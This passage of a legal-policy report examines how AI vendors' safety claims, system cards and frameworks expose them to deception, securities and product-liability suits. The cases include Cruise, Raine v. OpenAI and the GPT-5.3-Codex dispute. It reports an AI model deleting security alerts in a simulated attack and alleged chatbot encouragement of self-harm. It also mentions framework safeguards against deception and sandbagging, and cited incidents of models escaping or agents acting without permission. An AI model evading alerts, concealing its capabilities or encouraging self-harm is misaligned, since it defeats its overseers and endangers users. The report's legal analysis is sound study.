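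The investors also challenged the claim that Cruise's cars were "safer than a human driver". They described erratic driving and difficulty recognising children, but gave no figures for how often human drivers have the same problems. The judge said that without a baseline she could only speculate. This result favours a company that makes a comparison without publishing the data. The company would have less protection in an FTC case, because the FTC can ask what evidence it had when it made the claim.

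A claim over an apparently false statement can still fail for lack of evidence about what the speaker knew. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, sat on Cruise's board and received regular reports about the technology, but Kumar found nothing to show that Barra knew, or should have known, the particular facts that would have ruled out Level 4. She reached the same conclusion about two other GM executives who had used the term. The Level 4 claims therefore went ahead only against Cruise and two of its own executives, Kyle Vogt and Wayne West.

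In February 2026 Kumar dismissed the last claims against GM and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. The rest of the case continued, and Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* (2026) reported in June that the investors had asked the judge to let them sue as a class.

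Cruise's statements after the accident gave the investors another argument. The company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. Pao and colleagues explain that Cruise also had to report to regulators what had actually happened, and that the court compared the two accounts. They expect the same comparison in AI cases because state laws now require incident reports and risk summaries, which lawyers can check against a company's public statements.

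Such suits are still few but are becoming more common. Pao and colleagues report that Cornerstone Research, which tracks securities litigation, counted 16 AI-related class actions in 2025. That was 7 percent more than in 2024 and 129 percent more than in 2023, which implies about 15 and 7 in those years. The count covers all AI-related claims, so the number about safety is presumably smaller.

### Published test results

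For most AI vendors, the nearest equivalent of "Level 4" is a test score. Regulators have acted over several such scores, in very similar cases.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is something the system makes up. The Texas Attorney General alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, and announced a settlement under the state's consumer law in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that when it advertised such figures, it would either define the measure and explain how it had calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings.

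Pieces had invented the measure behind its figure, so a hospital could not tell what made a hallucination "severe", who decided, or how many summaries anyone had checked. An exact number can be nearly as hard to test as a slogan until the vendor publishes its method. Texas addressed this by making the company disclose more.

Two months later the FTC brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. It said the scanners had missed knives, including one that a student then used in a stabbing at school. Evolv settled and agreed not to make unsupported claims about detection, false alarms and how its product compared with metal detectors. It also had to let some schools cancel their contracts, which could cost a company with long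 contracts more than a small fine would.

In December 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software that had advertised "zero gender or racial bias". According to the FTC, the company lacked evidence for this claim and had also said it trained its software on millions of faces, when it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The settlement allows IntelliVision to make claims about accuracy and bias only if competent testing supports them.

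All three companies settled, so no judge decided whether their claims were deceptive. The companies were fairly small, and the disputed claims appeared in marketing, not in a long technical document where a frontier developer reports its results and their limits. The cases still show that regulators look for claims they can check, such as a number or an absolute word like "all" or "zero". A company without tests to support such a claim is in difficulty even before anyone proves it wrong.

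### The FTC's change of direction

The FTC's leadership changed in January 2025, and the agency has since narrowed its approach to AI in some respects while continuing to bring this kind of case. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said independent testing on general text had found it 53 percent accurate. Pao and colleagues note that in September the FTC ordered companies that offer companion chatbots to explain, among other things, what they had told users and parents about negative effects. That order was part of an inquiry and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

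The FTC's best-known reversal concerned Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. In 2024 the FTC alleged that customers could use one of Rytr's features to produce fake product reviews in bulk, and it obtained an order barring the company from selling any such service. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

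The Rytr reversal has limited bearing on safety disclosure. The FTC had accused Rytr of supplying a tool that other people might use to deceive, whereas it accused Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado of making false or unsupported claims about their own products. An AI vendor may reasonably take the reversal as a sign that the FTC has become less willing to hold it responsible for what its users do, but it would be rash to assume that the FTC will also tolerate invented test results.

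Groups with quite different politics criticized the FTC's July 2026 proposal on undisclosed steering of AI models' answers. ICLE argued that AI companies exercise editorial judgment when they train a model, and that the First Amendment protects the results. It also doubted that the companies had promised accuracy. OpenAI says that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic's consumer terms tell users to confirm outputs independently before relying on them.

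In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked the FTC to withdraw the entire proposal. They argued that a language model has no neutral baseline for a developer to return to, because developers make choices at every stage of training. They also argued that an agency deciding which outputs were accurate enough would be judging viewpoints.

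Both sets of critics nevertheless accept that the FTC can act over false claims in marketing. The digital-rights groups say it keeps "ample authority" over what AI companies say about security, and ICLE supports careful cases over false factual claims about a product. They object to policing a model's output, whereas safety disclosures are almost entirely a vendor's statements about its model.

The disclaimers that ICLE quotes would help a vendor accused of promising perfect answers much more than one that published a false test result. A customer cannot learn from a general warning about errors that the company never measured the error rate it advertises, and the FTC has long held that companies cannot use fine print to correct a misleading headline.

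### Did GPT-5.3-Codex breach OpenAI's framework?

All the cases so far concern what a company said about its product at the time. A safety framework also contains promises about what the company will do. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is the first public argument about whether California's SB 53 makes such promises binding.

Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety framework. For models in that category, the framework calls for safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have left these safeguards out.

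OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card published with the model, Nolan reports. It interprets the wording as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on tests and the judgment of its internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

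Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on a measure of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card contains evidence for both sides. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with about 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one exercise it set off alarms, found a key in a log file, used the key to get into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Improvement alone does not show that the model reached a threshold, however, and outside testers at the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in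 a separate test of multi-stage attacks.

A legal case would probably depend less on these results than on who gets to interpret the framework. If OpenAI's later explanation is decisive, a company can write a loose rule and decide what it meant when the rule becomes inconvenient. The explanation may matter little if a court reads the framework as an informed outsider would. One possible model is consumer law, where the FTC can hold a company liable for the false meaning of an advertisement even if the advertisement has another reasonable meaning that is true. SB 53 has no such rule about frameworks, so it is unclear whether a court would apply the same approach.

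It would be easier to argue that OpenAI broke its framework than that it lied. The company stated its interpretation openly in the system card, which would help it claim SB 53's good-faith defence for statements. SB 53 has no comparable defence for failing to follow the framework.

California had not said by February whether it would act. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety and transparency laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint is one side's reading of an untested law.

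### Four sentences compared

Suppose that an AI vendor publishes these four sentences on its website:

- "We take safety seriously."
- "We red-team every model."
- "Our model blocked 99% of attacks on test X."
- "We will not release a model above threshold Y."

"We take safety seriously" carries the least legal risk for the vendor because no one could say what would make it false. The SolarWinds ruling is a good indication of how a judge would treat it. The statement might still contribute to a misleading overall impression alongside a more concrete claim, but it would be hard to build a case on it alone.

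"We red-team every model" is riskier than it sounds, because of the word "every". Pao and colleagues advise companies to search their public statements for such words, since they turn a general message into a claim a plaintiff can test. One model released without red-teaming would make the sentence false, and vendors release many small variants and updates. But the sentence doesn't specify how much red-teaming the vendor does. A company that gave two employees an afternoon with each model could say the statement was true, and a regulator would have to argue that customers expect "red-team" to mean more than that.

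The 99 percent figure carries more legal risk, but the vendor can control that risk. If the vendor ran the test properly and kept the records, the sentence is true. The vendor could be liable if it ran the test ten times and published the best result, or if test X contained only old attacks already in the model's training data. Readers might also take the figure to mean the model will stop 99 percent of real attacks. A careful vendor would explain beside the number what the test covers, who ran it, and how the result might differ in use.

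"We will not release a model above threshold Y" leaves a large developer the most exposed, because keeping the promise depends on decisions it will make after publication, possibly when a competitor's product is already on sale. Ordinary fraud law would require proof that the company never meant to keep the promise. But if a developer covered by SB 53 puts the sentence in its framework, releasing such a model may itself be a violation, whatever the company originally intended. The developer could reduce this risk by openly changing the framework before the release. New York's law will require developers to publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days.

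For a small vendor outside the state frontier laws, a false test score might well carry more legal risk than a broken promise. The FTC or a state could still act over the promise, but the false score would be easier to prove.

### Does this reward vagueness?

A vendor's lawyer might conclude from these cases that the company should publish only general safety statements. SolarWinds' podcasts were legally safe, while its detailed page for customers led to two years of litigation. Cruise got into trouble by using an engineering term. OpenAI's best defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is that its own rule was unclear. Pao and colleagues recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because it is harder to measure against a defined standard. ICLE warns that enforcing deception law too broadly would encourage AI companies to tell consumers less.

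The objection is partly right, because deception law does not generally reward specificity, and a false specific statement is much easier to challenge than a false vague one. A company that publishes nothing about a test has usually made no claim to challenge. Frontier developers have less freedom to stay silent because state law requires them to publish on certain subjects, but they can still write their frameworks vaguely.

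The Cruise opinion complicates the advice to stay vague. Plain language did not protect the phrase "the human out of the loop". The phrase "fully driverless" survived the challenge largely because Cruise and GM had explained in detail what they meant by it and how much they relied on remote staff. If Cruise had hidden its remote operators, its investors would have had a much better argument that the phrase misled them.

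A vague safety statement also protects a company less once other records exist. Suppose a chief executive says the company has strong safeguards across all its products, while a transparency report filed under state law describes safeguards for only one model family. The broad statement can then be checked against the report. Pao and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the new laws produce more documents, although they acknowledge that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery.

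Companies that doubt their own claims have the strongest incentive to be vague. This is partly good, because it discourages them from publishing numbers they cannot support. The incentive does more harm when an honest company is uncertain, as with a new test that nobody has validated or a promise about a model that does not yet exist. For test results, the Pieces settlement suggests a workable compromise, which is to publish the figure with its definition and method. A promise not to release a dangerous model is harder to qualify, because with enough qualifications it no longer commits the company to anything.

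## How published tests and warnings are used when someone is harmed

A vendor that publishes an accurate test result is unlikely to be liable for deception, but the result can still be used against it in an injury suit. The injured person has to prove that the product was dangerous or the vendor careless, and the result can help prove either.

Suppose a vendor reports in its chatbot's system card that the safeguards against self-harm fail "in 3% of long conversations". A user comes to harm after a long conversation, and his family sues. The family and the vendor will probably both want the jury to see that line.

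### What each side can do with the 3 percent

The family will use the figure to prove what the vendor knew. In a failure-to-warn claim, a vendor can hardly deny knowing a result it published. If the vendor had never run the test, the family would need experts to show that a reasonable company would have run one, and what it would have found. A family suing another vendor could also cite the card to show that the industry could have found the problem, because California's strict-liability rule covers dangers that were knowable from the science of the time.

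A company is not necessarily negligent because it knows its product sometimes fails, since almost every product does. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed the usual test as a formula, under which a company is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. The 3 percent failure rate in the card is part of P. If people in distress have a million long conversations with the chatbot in a year, its safeguards fail in 30,000 of them at that rate. If one failure in 10,000 leads to a death, three people die that year, and a jury can weigh those deaths against the burden of ending or redirecting such conversations. The card doesn't give the other numbers, so the lawyers would argue over those, and over whether the test conversations resembled real ones.

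The figure can also increase how much the vendor has to pay. California allows punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to compensation, where there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes conscious disregard for other people's safety, which is easier to prove if the vendor measured the failure rate and released the model anyway. A company generally pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it, so the family's lawyers will ask which executives saw the figure before the release.

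If the vendor's safety framework had also promised not to release a model that fails more than 1 percent of the time, the family could argue that the vendor broke its own rule. American courts commonly let juries consider a company's safety rules as evidence of what care was practical. They generally don't treat those rules as the legal standard, because that would penalise companies for aiming higher than the law requires. Jurors may find this distinction hard to apply.

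Another theory concerns protection that the defendant had no obligation to provide. Under sections 323 and 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, someone who takes on a task that protects other people must do it with reasonable care, even if unpaid. Section 323 covers services to the injured person. Section 324A covers services to one party that protect another, as when a contractor inspects a factory's machines for its owner and a worker depends on the result. Under either section, the defendant is liable if its carelessness increased the risk, or if the harm came from someone's reliance on the service. Section 324A also applies if the defendant took over a duty that the party receiving the service owed to the victim.

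The 3 percent figure fits this theory badly because it is a test result, not an offer of a service. A sentence such as "our staff review conversations that suggest a risk of suicide" fits much better. If the staff had stopped reviewing them, a mother who let her son use the chatbot because of that sentence could say she had relied on it.

The vendor will present the 3 percent rate as evidence of care, because it looked for the weakness, measured it and told people, and may have cut the rate from 10 percent before release. It will also call the card a warning. In many states a jury can divide responsibility among those at fault, so a warning that the user ignored may reduce what the vendor pays even if it doesn't defeat the claim.

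The rules of evidence favour the family, which can generally show the jury the card as an admission by the vendor. If the vendor offers the card to prove that its tests were sound, courts will usually exclude it as hearsay, because it is an out-of-court statement in the vendor's own favour. The vendor will probably have to produce the test records instead and call the people who ran the tests, whom the family's lawyers can then cross-examine.

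### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that the chatbot discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a note. Much of the complaint's case about OpenAI's decisions comes from documents that OpenAI published.

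One of these is the Model Spec, in which OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave. The lawyers compare three sets of rules. Guidelines from July 2022 listed self-harm among the inappropriate content that ChatGPT should refuse. OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. In that version, OpenAI told the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation". A February 2025 revision left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking "extra care in risky situations".

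The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI removed a working safeguard to keep people talking. The older rule also helps them show that a safer design was feasible, since OpenAI had already used one. If OpenAI had kept its instructions private, the family could not have made this argument until discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents.

OpenAI's published rules support the family less clearly than the complaint suggests. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it. That wording does not clearly ban all discussion with a suicidal person, though the family's lawyers read it that way. The 2025 version said the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". OpenAI could argue that cutting off a person in distress is also dangerous. But if ChatGPT behaved as the quoted conversations suggest, it broke OpenAI's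 published rule, and the family can use that rule as evidence of the care OpenAI thought necessary.

The closest real example to the invented 3 percent is in the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2025. According to the complaint, GPT-4o had scored 100 percent in a category called "self-harm/instructions" when testers sent one prompt at a time. When OpenAI tested it on conversations with several turns, it scored 73.5 percent, a failure rate of 26.5 percent. The lawyers say only that the card "suggests" OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on isolated prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations.

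Adam had died almost four months before that card came out, so it is good evidence that GPT-4o had the weakness but weaker evidence that OpenAI knew of it while he was using the model. The family can argue that strict liability covers dangers OpenAI could have discovered, and a test it ran in 2025 was presumably possible in 2024. They can also point to a blog post that OpenAI published on the day they sued. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions, where parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". The words "over time" imply that OpenAI knew earlier, but they don't establish when.

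The lawyers do not entirely welcome that admission. Later in the complaint, they call the explanation a distraction from the decision to drop the refusal rule, and they say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. A deliberate decision to weaken a rule supports punitive damages much better than a technical weakness OpenAI was trying to fix. A vendor that publishes a weakness can therefore give the jury a more innocent explanation for what happened.

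Good test results can also hurt a vendor. The complaint says OpenAI's moderation tool, which scans messages for harmful content, detects self-harm material with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. It flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The lawyers use the tool's accuracy to argue that OpenAI could have intervened and had no excuse for failing to.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025 by blaming Adam's "misuse" of the product, NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company's terms forbid people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also cited a clause in which users accept that they use the service at their "sole risk". It argued that Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms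 from liability for other people's content, bars the claims.

OpenAI also relied on warnings, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had failed to heed this. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's position that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and its account that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used the product. In a post the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to make its case respectfully and with sensitivity to private information.

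OpenAI's publications weaken the misuse defence. Misuse generally excuses a maker only if the maker could not have foreseen it, and the Model Spec contains instructions for conversations about suicide. A system card that describes how testers talked a model out of its safeguards would also weaken the defence, because it would show that the vendor expected users to try. The 100 referrals are stronger evidence for the defence, though a jury might wonder why the response stayed the same after so many.

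In its answer, OpenAI also said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental-health tests before release. The complaint alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary report on its practices, describes more than 100 outside red-teamers who worked in 45 languages and had access to versions of GPT-4o "for several months before deployment". Both accounts could be true if outsiders tested early versions for months while staff rushed the final checks. The report would help OpenAI show that it made an effort, but less so if none of those testers held the kind of long, emotional conversation that Adam did.

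No jury has yet weighed this evidence. In February 2026 a California court agreed to coordinate Raine with similar cases in San Francisco and Los Angeles, listed in the *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). There were twelve cases at that point, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). One is Shamblin v. OpenAI, over the death of a 23-year-old. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) treats that case as an early guide to how plaintiffs will apply product liability to AI. As of August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

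Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, filed three more suits in October and expects them to join the others. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, the group says, had no history of mental-health problems. If that is right, OpenAI cannot defend itself as it did against the Raines, by pointing to suicidal thoughts that began before he used the product. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in the same week, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

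### A chief executive who took over the safety work

Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He alleges that in the weeks before, GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. His complaint, dated July 2026, makes most of the same claims as Raine and adds a negligent undertaking claim against Altman alone.

The claim begins with OpenAI's duty to make its products safe for consumers. It had set up teams to do that work, and Lines alleges that nobody expected Altman to do it. Altman then took charge so that OpenAI could release GPT-4o a day before a competitor's model, and ordered the safety work finished within days despite his own experts' objections. Lines argues that this made him personally responsible for doing the work with reasonable care.

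Lines uses two of the three grounds in section 324A, increased risk and a duty taken over from someone else. He leaves out the third, reliance, so he doesn't have to prove that he read or believed anything OpenAI had published about safety, which few users could prove.

Altman can reply that a chief executive who directs his own company's work is doing his job and has not volunteered for anything. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could help him. The version published before GPT-4o's release made the company's leadership responsible for decisions on matters the framework covered, although the board of directors could reverse them. A framework that reserved those decisions for an independent safety board would have helped Lines instead. The claim also shows signs of haste. One paragraph refers to "Sam's death", although Lines's first name is Michael and he is alive, so his lawyers presumably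 adapted it from another case.

If the claim succeeds, executives might avoid safety decisions to escape personal liability, when most people would want them more involved. Lines's lawyers could answer that they object to an executive who cut the safety work short, and that one who gave the safety team more time would have nothing to fear.

The complaint also uses OpenAI's safety messages and public admissions as evidence against it. It alleges that crisis-line referrals gave users a "false impression of safety" while the model continued the conversation. It quotes OpenAI's later admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". To show knowledge, it cites Altman's remark that many people use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach and that "we haven't figured that out yet".

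### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits are asking for a court order to stop the companies' conduct, not for compensation. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the escape of OpenAI's models in July and other incidents in which AI agents acted without permission. It then relies heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about the dangers.

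The plaintiffs' lawyers quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a passage on insurance from Anthropic's share-offering document. Most injury suits accuse a company of hiding a danger, but these plaintiffs say the defendants have been "frank" and, unfortunately, "are not wrong".

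California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff can seek an order to stop the practice or return money, but not damages. The plaintiff must have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an advocacy organisation can meet that requirement by diverting staff time to respond to a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits may therefore be able to sue without an injured user, and without tracing an injury to one model's failure.

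These warnings are much weaker evidence than the invented 3 percent figure. The figure describes a particular safeguard in a particular product, and a jury can ask what it would have cost to improve it. A remark that AI might end the world shows that the speaker saw a danger, but not what a careful company would have done differently. The companies can also argue that judges are badly placed to decide whether a whole technology should continue, and should leave that to legislatures.

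The suit supports the fear that a company's candour will be used against it, but only up to a point. The lawyers sued Meta even though the remark they quote from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is a mild one, that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns".

### What a jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The most similar case with a verdict comes from the car industry. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

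Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. It argued that McGee alone was at fault, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned him about two-thirds of the blame and Tesla a third. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to the defence law firm WSHB, this was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

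The jury could compare Tesla's warnings with its promotion of the product. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, thinks the verdict matters mainly because jurors saw internal evidence and weighed how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict later that month. Tesla argued, among other things, that the jury should never have heard Elon Musk's past statements about self-driving, according to Hawkins in *Tesla asks court to toss wrongful death verdict*. An AI vendor could face the same problem if its chief executive describes a product less cautiously than its system card does.

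Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal was still pending in August. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, especially since the jury found McGee primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the insurance and technology groups that joined its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* ask the court to vacate the whole verdict. On its case page, the Chamber objects to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

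Electrek reports that the Florida Attorney General's office also filed arguments in the appeal, and that those arguments overlap with a failed state bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems. The same office is suing OpenAI over the company's public claims about safety.

The appeal could remove most of the award, since punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of it. Even so, the verdict shows that warnings can affect how a jury assigns blame. The jury held Tesla liable despite its warnings, but put most of the blame on the driver those warnings were meant for.

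### Does a warning reach the person at risk?

McGee had a manual and a dashboard, but someone talking to a chatbot late at night is unlikely to have read its system card. A warning generally has to be one that would reach the people in danger and that they would understand. "Fails in 3% of long conversations", deep in a long technical report, is hard to call a warning to a teenager. A message in the chat window after two hours of conversation would be far better. The card might even weaken the vendor's position, because it proves that the company could describe the danger clearly but told only specialists.

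Some victims never use the product. In a federal case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a part in both deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes the judge's procedural ruling in April 2026, which refused to pause the case for the state proceedings. A woman is also suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. A system card cannot usefully warn a bystander. At most, it can prompt the vendor, or a business that uses the model, to add protection.

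Vendors have a better argument when they sell to businesses. Under the sophisticated-user rule, a maker need not warn people of dangers that their training should have taught them. In a 2008 case, the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a certified air-conditioning technician who said nobody had told him a refrigerant could produce toxic gas when heated. A related rule from a 2016 asbestos case protects a supplier that warns its buyer, or sells to a buyer that already knows the danger, if the supplier also reasonably relies on that buyer to pass the warning on.

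Suppose a hospital builds a patient-support service on the model with the 3 percent failure rate. The vendor can argue that it disclosed the rate to a knowledgeable buyer, who should have limited the length of conversations or had nurses monitor the service. The card also hurts the hospital's position, because it is evidence that the hospital knew the rate. But the vendor may have measured that rate on its own app, with its own instructions to the model, while the hospital has changed the instructions and serves sicker people. The hospital could reasonably reply that the vendor never gave it a failure rate for the service it was running.

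Under the learned-intermediary rule, a prescription drug maker usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, because the patient can get the drug only through a professional who knows both the drug and the patient. A hospital's chatbot might be a close parallel if a clinician decides which patients use it and checks on them. A consumer who downloads an app has no professional in that role.

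Even a warning that reaches the right person may not protect the vendor from liability. Many courts hold that a maker cannot rely on a warning when a reasonable design change would have removed the danger. If the vendor could easily have ended or redirected the failing conversations, it could lose the design claim even after defeating the warning claim.

### Contracts that take back the reassurance

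Vendors also try to limit liability through their terms. When the Raines sued OpenAI, the company's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was higher. For a subscriber paying $20 a month, that is at most $240. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 used the same $100 figure or six months' payments. Such terms make the user bear nearly all the cost if any protections described on the vendor's safety page fail.

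Such caps protect companies less than their wording suggests when someone has been physically hurt. American courts generally don't let a seller use standard terms to escape product liability for injuring a consumer. California law also voids contract terms that excuse a company from its own fraud or wilful injury, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that this covers caps on damages as well as complete exclusions. Minors in California can usually cancel their contracts, and bystanders never agreed to the terms.

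Courts enforce these terms much more readily between businesses. In late 2023, OpenAI's standard business terms limited its liability to roughly a year's fees. OpenAI promised to indemnify customers (cover their losses) if someone claimed that its services infringed intellectual property, and customers had to indemnify OpenAI against claims over the applications they built. Under terms like these, a hospital would be protected if the model copied a novel, but could owe OpenAI money if a patient sued over the hospital's service. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a small clinic probably cannot.

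The contract determines who ultimately pays, but a patient's family could still sue both companies. The vendor would then use the contract to recover its losses from the hospital. If the hospital could not pay, the vendor would bear the loss despite its indemnity.

A hospital that bought the service after reading the card will struggle to argue that the vendor misled it about long conversations. If the true rate turns out to be 6 percent instead of the published 3 percent, the hospital may have no claim unless the contract makes the figure a warranty, meaning a binding promise about the product. A careful buyer would ask for the contract to include the figure and to require notice whenever a new version of the model changes it.

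### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes several of these arguments harder for vendors. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data.

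The injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, so the basic claim doesn't depend on whether the vendor knew about the 3 percent failure rate, though the figure helps to show how safe the product was.

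Under the directive, a court must consider how the maker presented the product, including its labelling and instructions. It must also consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A safety page that presents a chatbot as suitable for teenagers in distress would raise the level of safety people can expect. A plain warning, placed where users will see it, that the chatbot is unsuitable for long conversations about mental health may lower that level. But according to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Overstating safety can therefore hurt a vendor more than listing every weakness in a system card can help it.

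Publishing nothing also protects a vendor less in Europe than in the United States. Once an injured person presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court must presume the product defective unless the maker proves otherwise. This is a large change, because European claimants have traditionally had much less access to a company's files than American ones. A published failure rate might make a claim plausible enough for the claimant to request the full test records.

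Makers can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with existing scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may restrict this defence. A vendor that published the 3 percent figure would lose this defence, and competitors with similar systems probably would too. Vendors also remain responsible for defects that their later software updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

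Under the directive, a contract cannot limit what a maker owes an injured person, so the $240 cap would not limit such a claim. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on a maker's responsibilities. If a company builds a vendor's model into its own product, the company and the vendor can both be liable for a defect in the model. The hospital in the earlier example might therefore share liability with the vendor if it had altered the system enough, but the card alone would not shift responsibility to the hospital.

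The directive's preamble also says that information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. This makes it uncertain whether the directive covers harmful chatbot answers. A vendor could argue that such an answer is only information. The claimant would reply that the defect is in the software, which produced the answer after its safeguards failed. A published failure rate for those safeguards would support that reply.

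## Laws that offer protection in exchange for disclosure

A vendor that publishes a failure rate gives injured people evidence to use against it. A safe harbor offsets that risk by limiting liability for companies that meet stated conditions. Several American states have such laws for cybersecurity, and legislators have since tried the same approach for AI.

### How a safe harbor works

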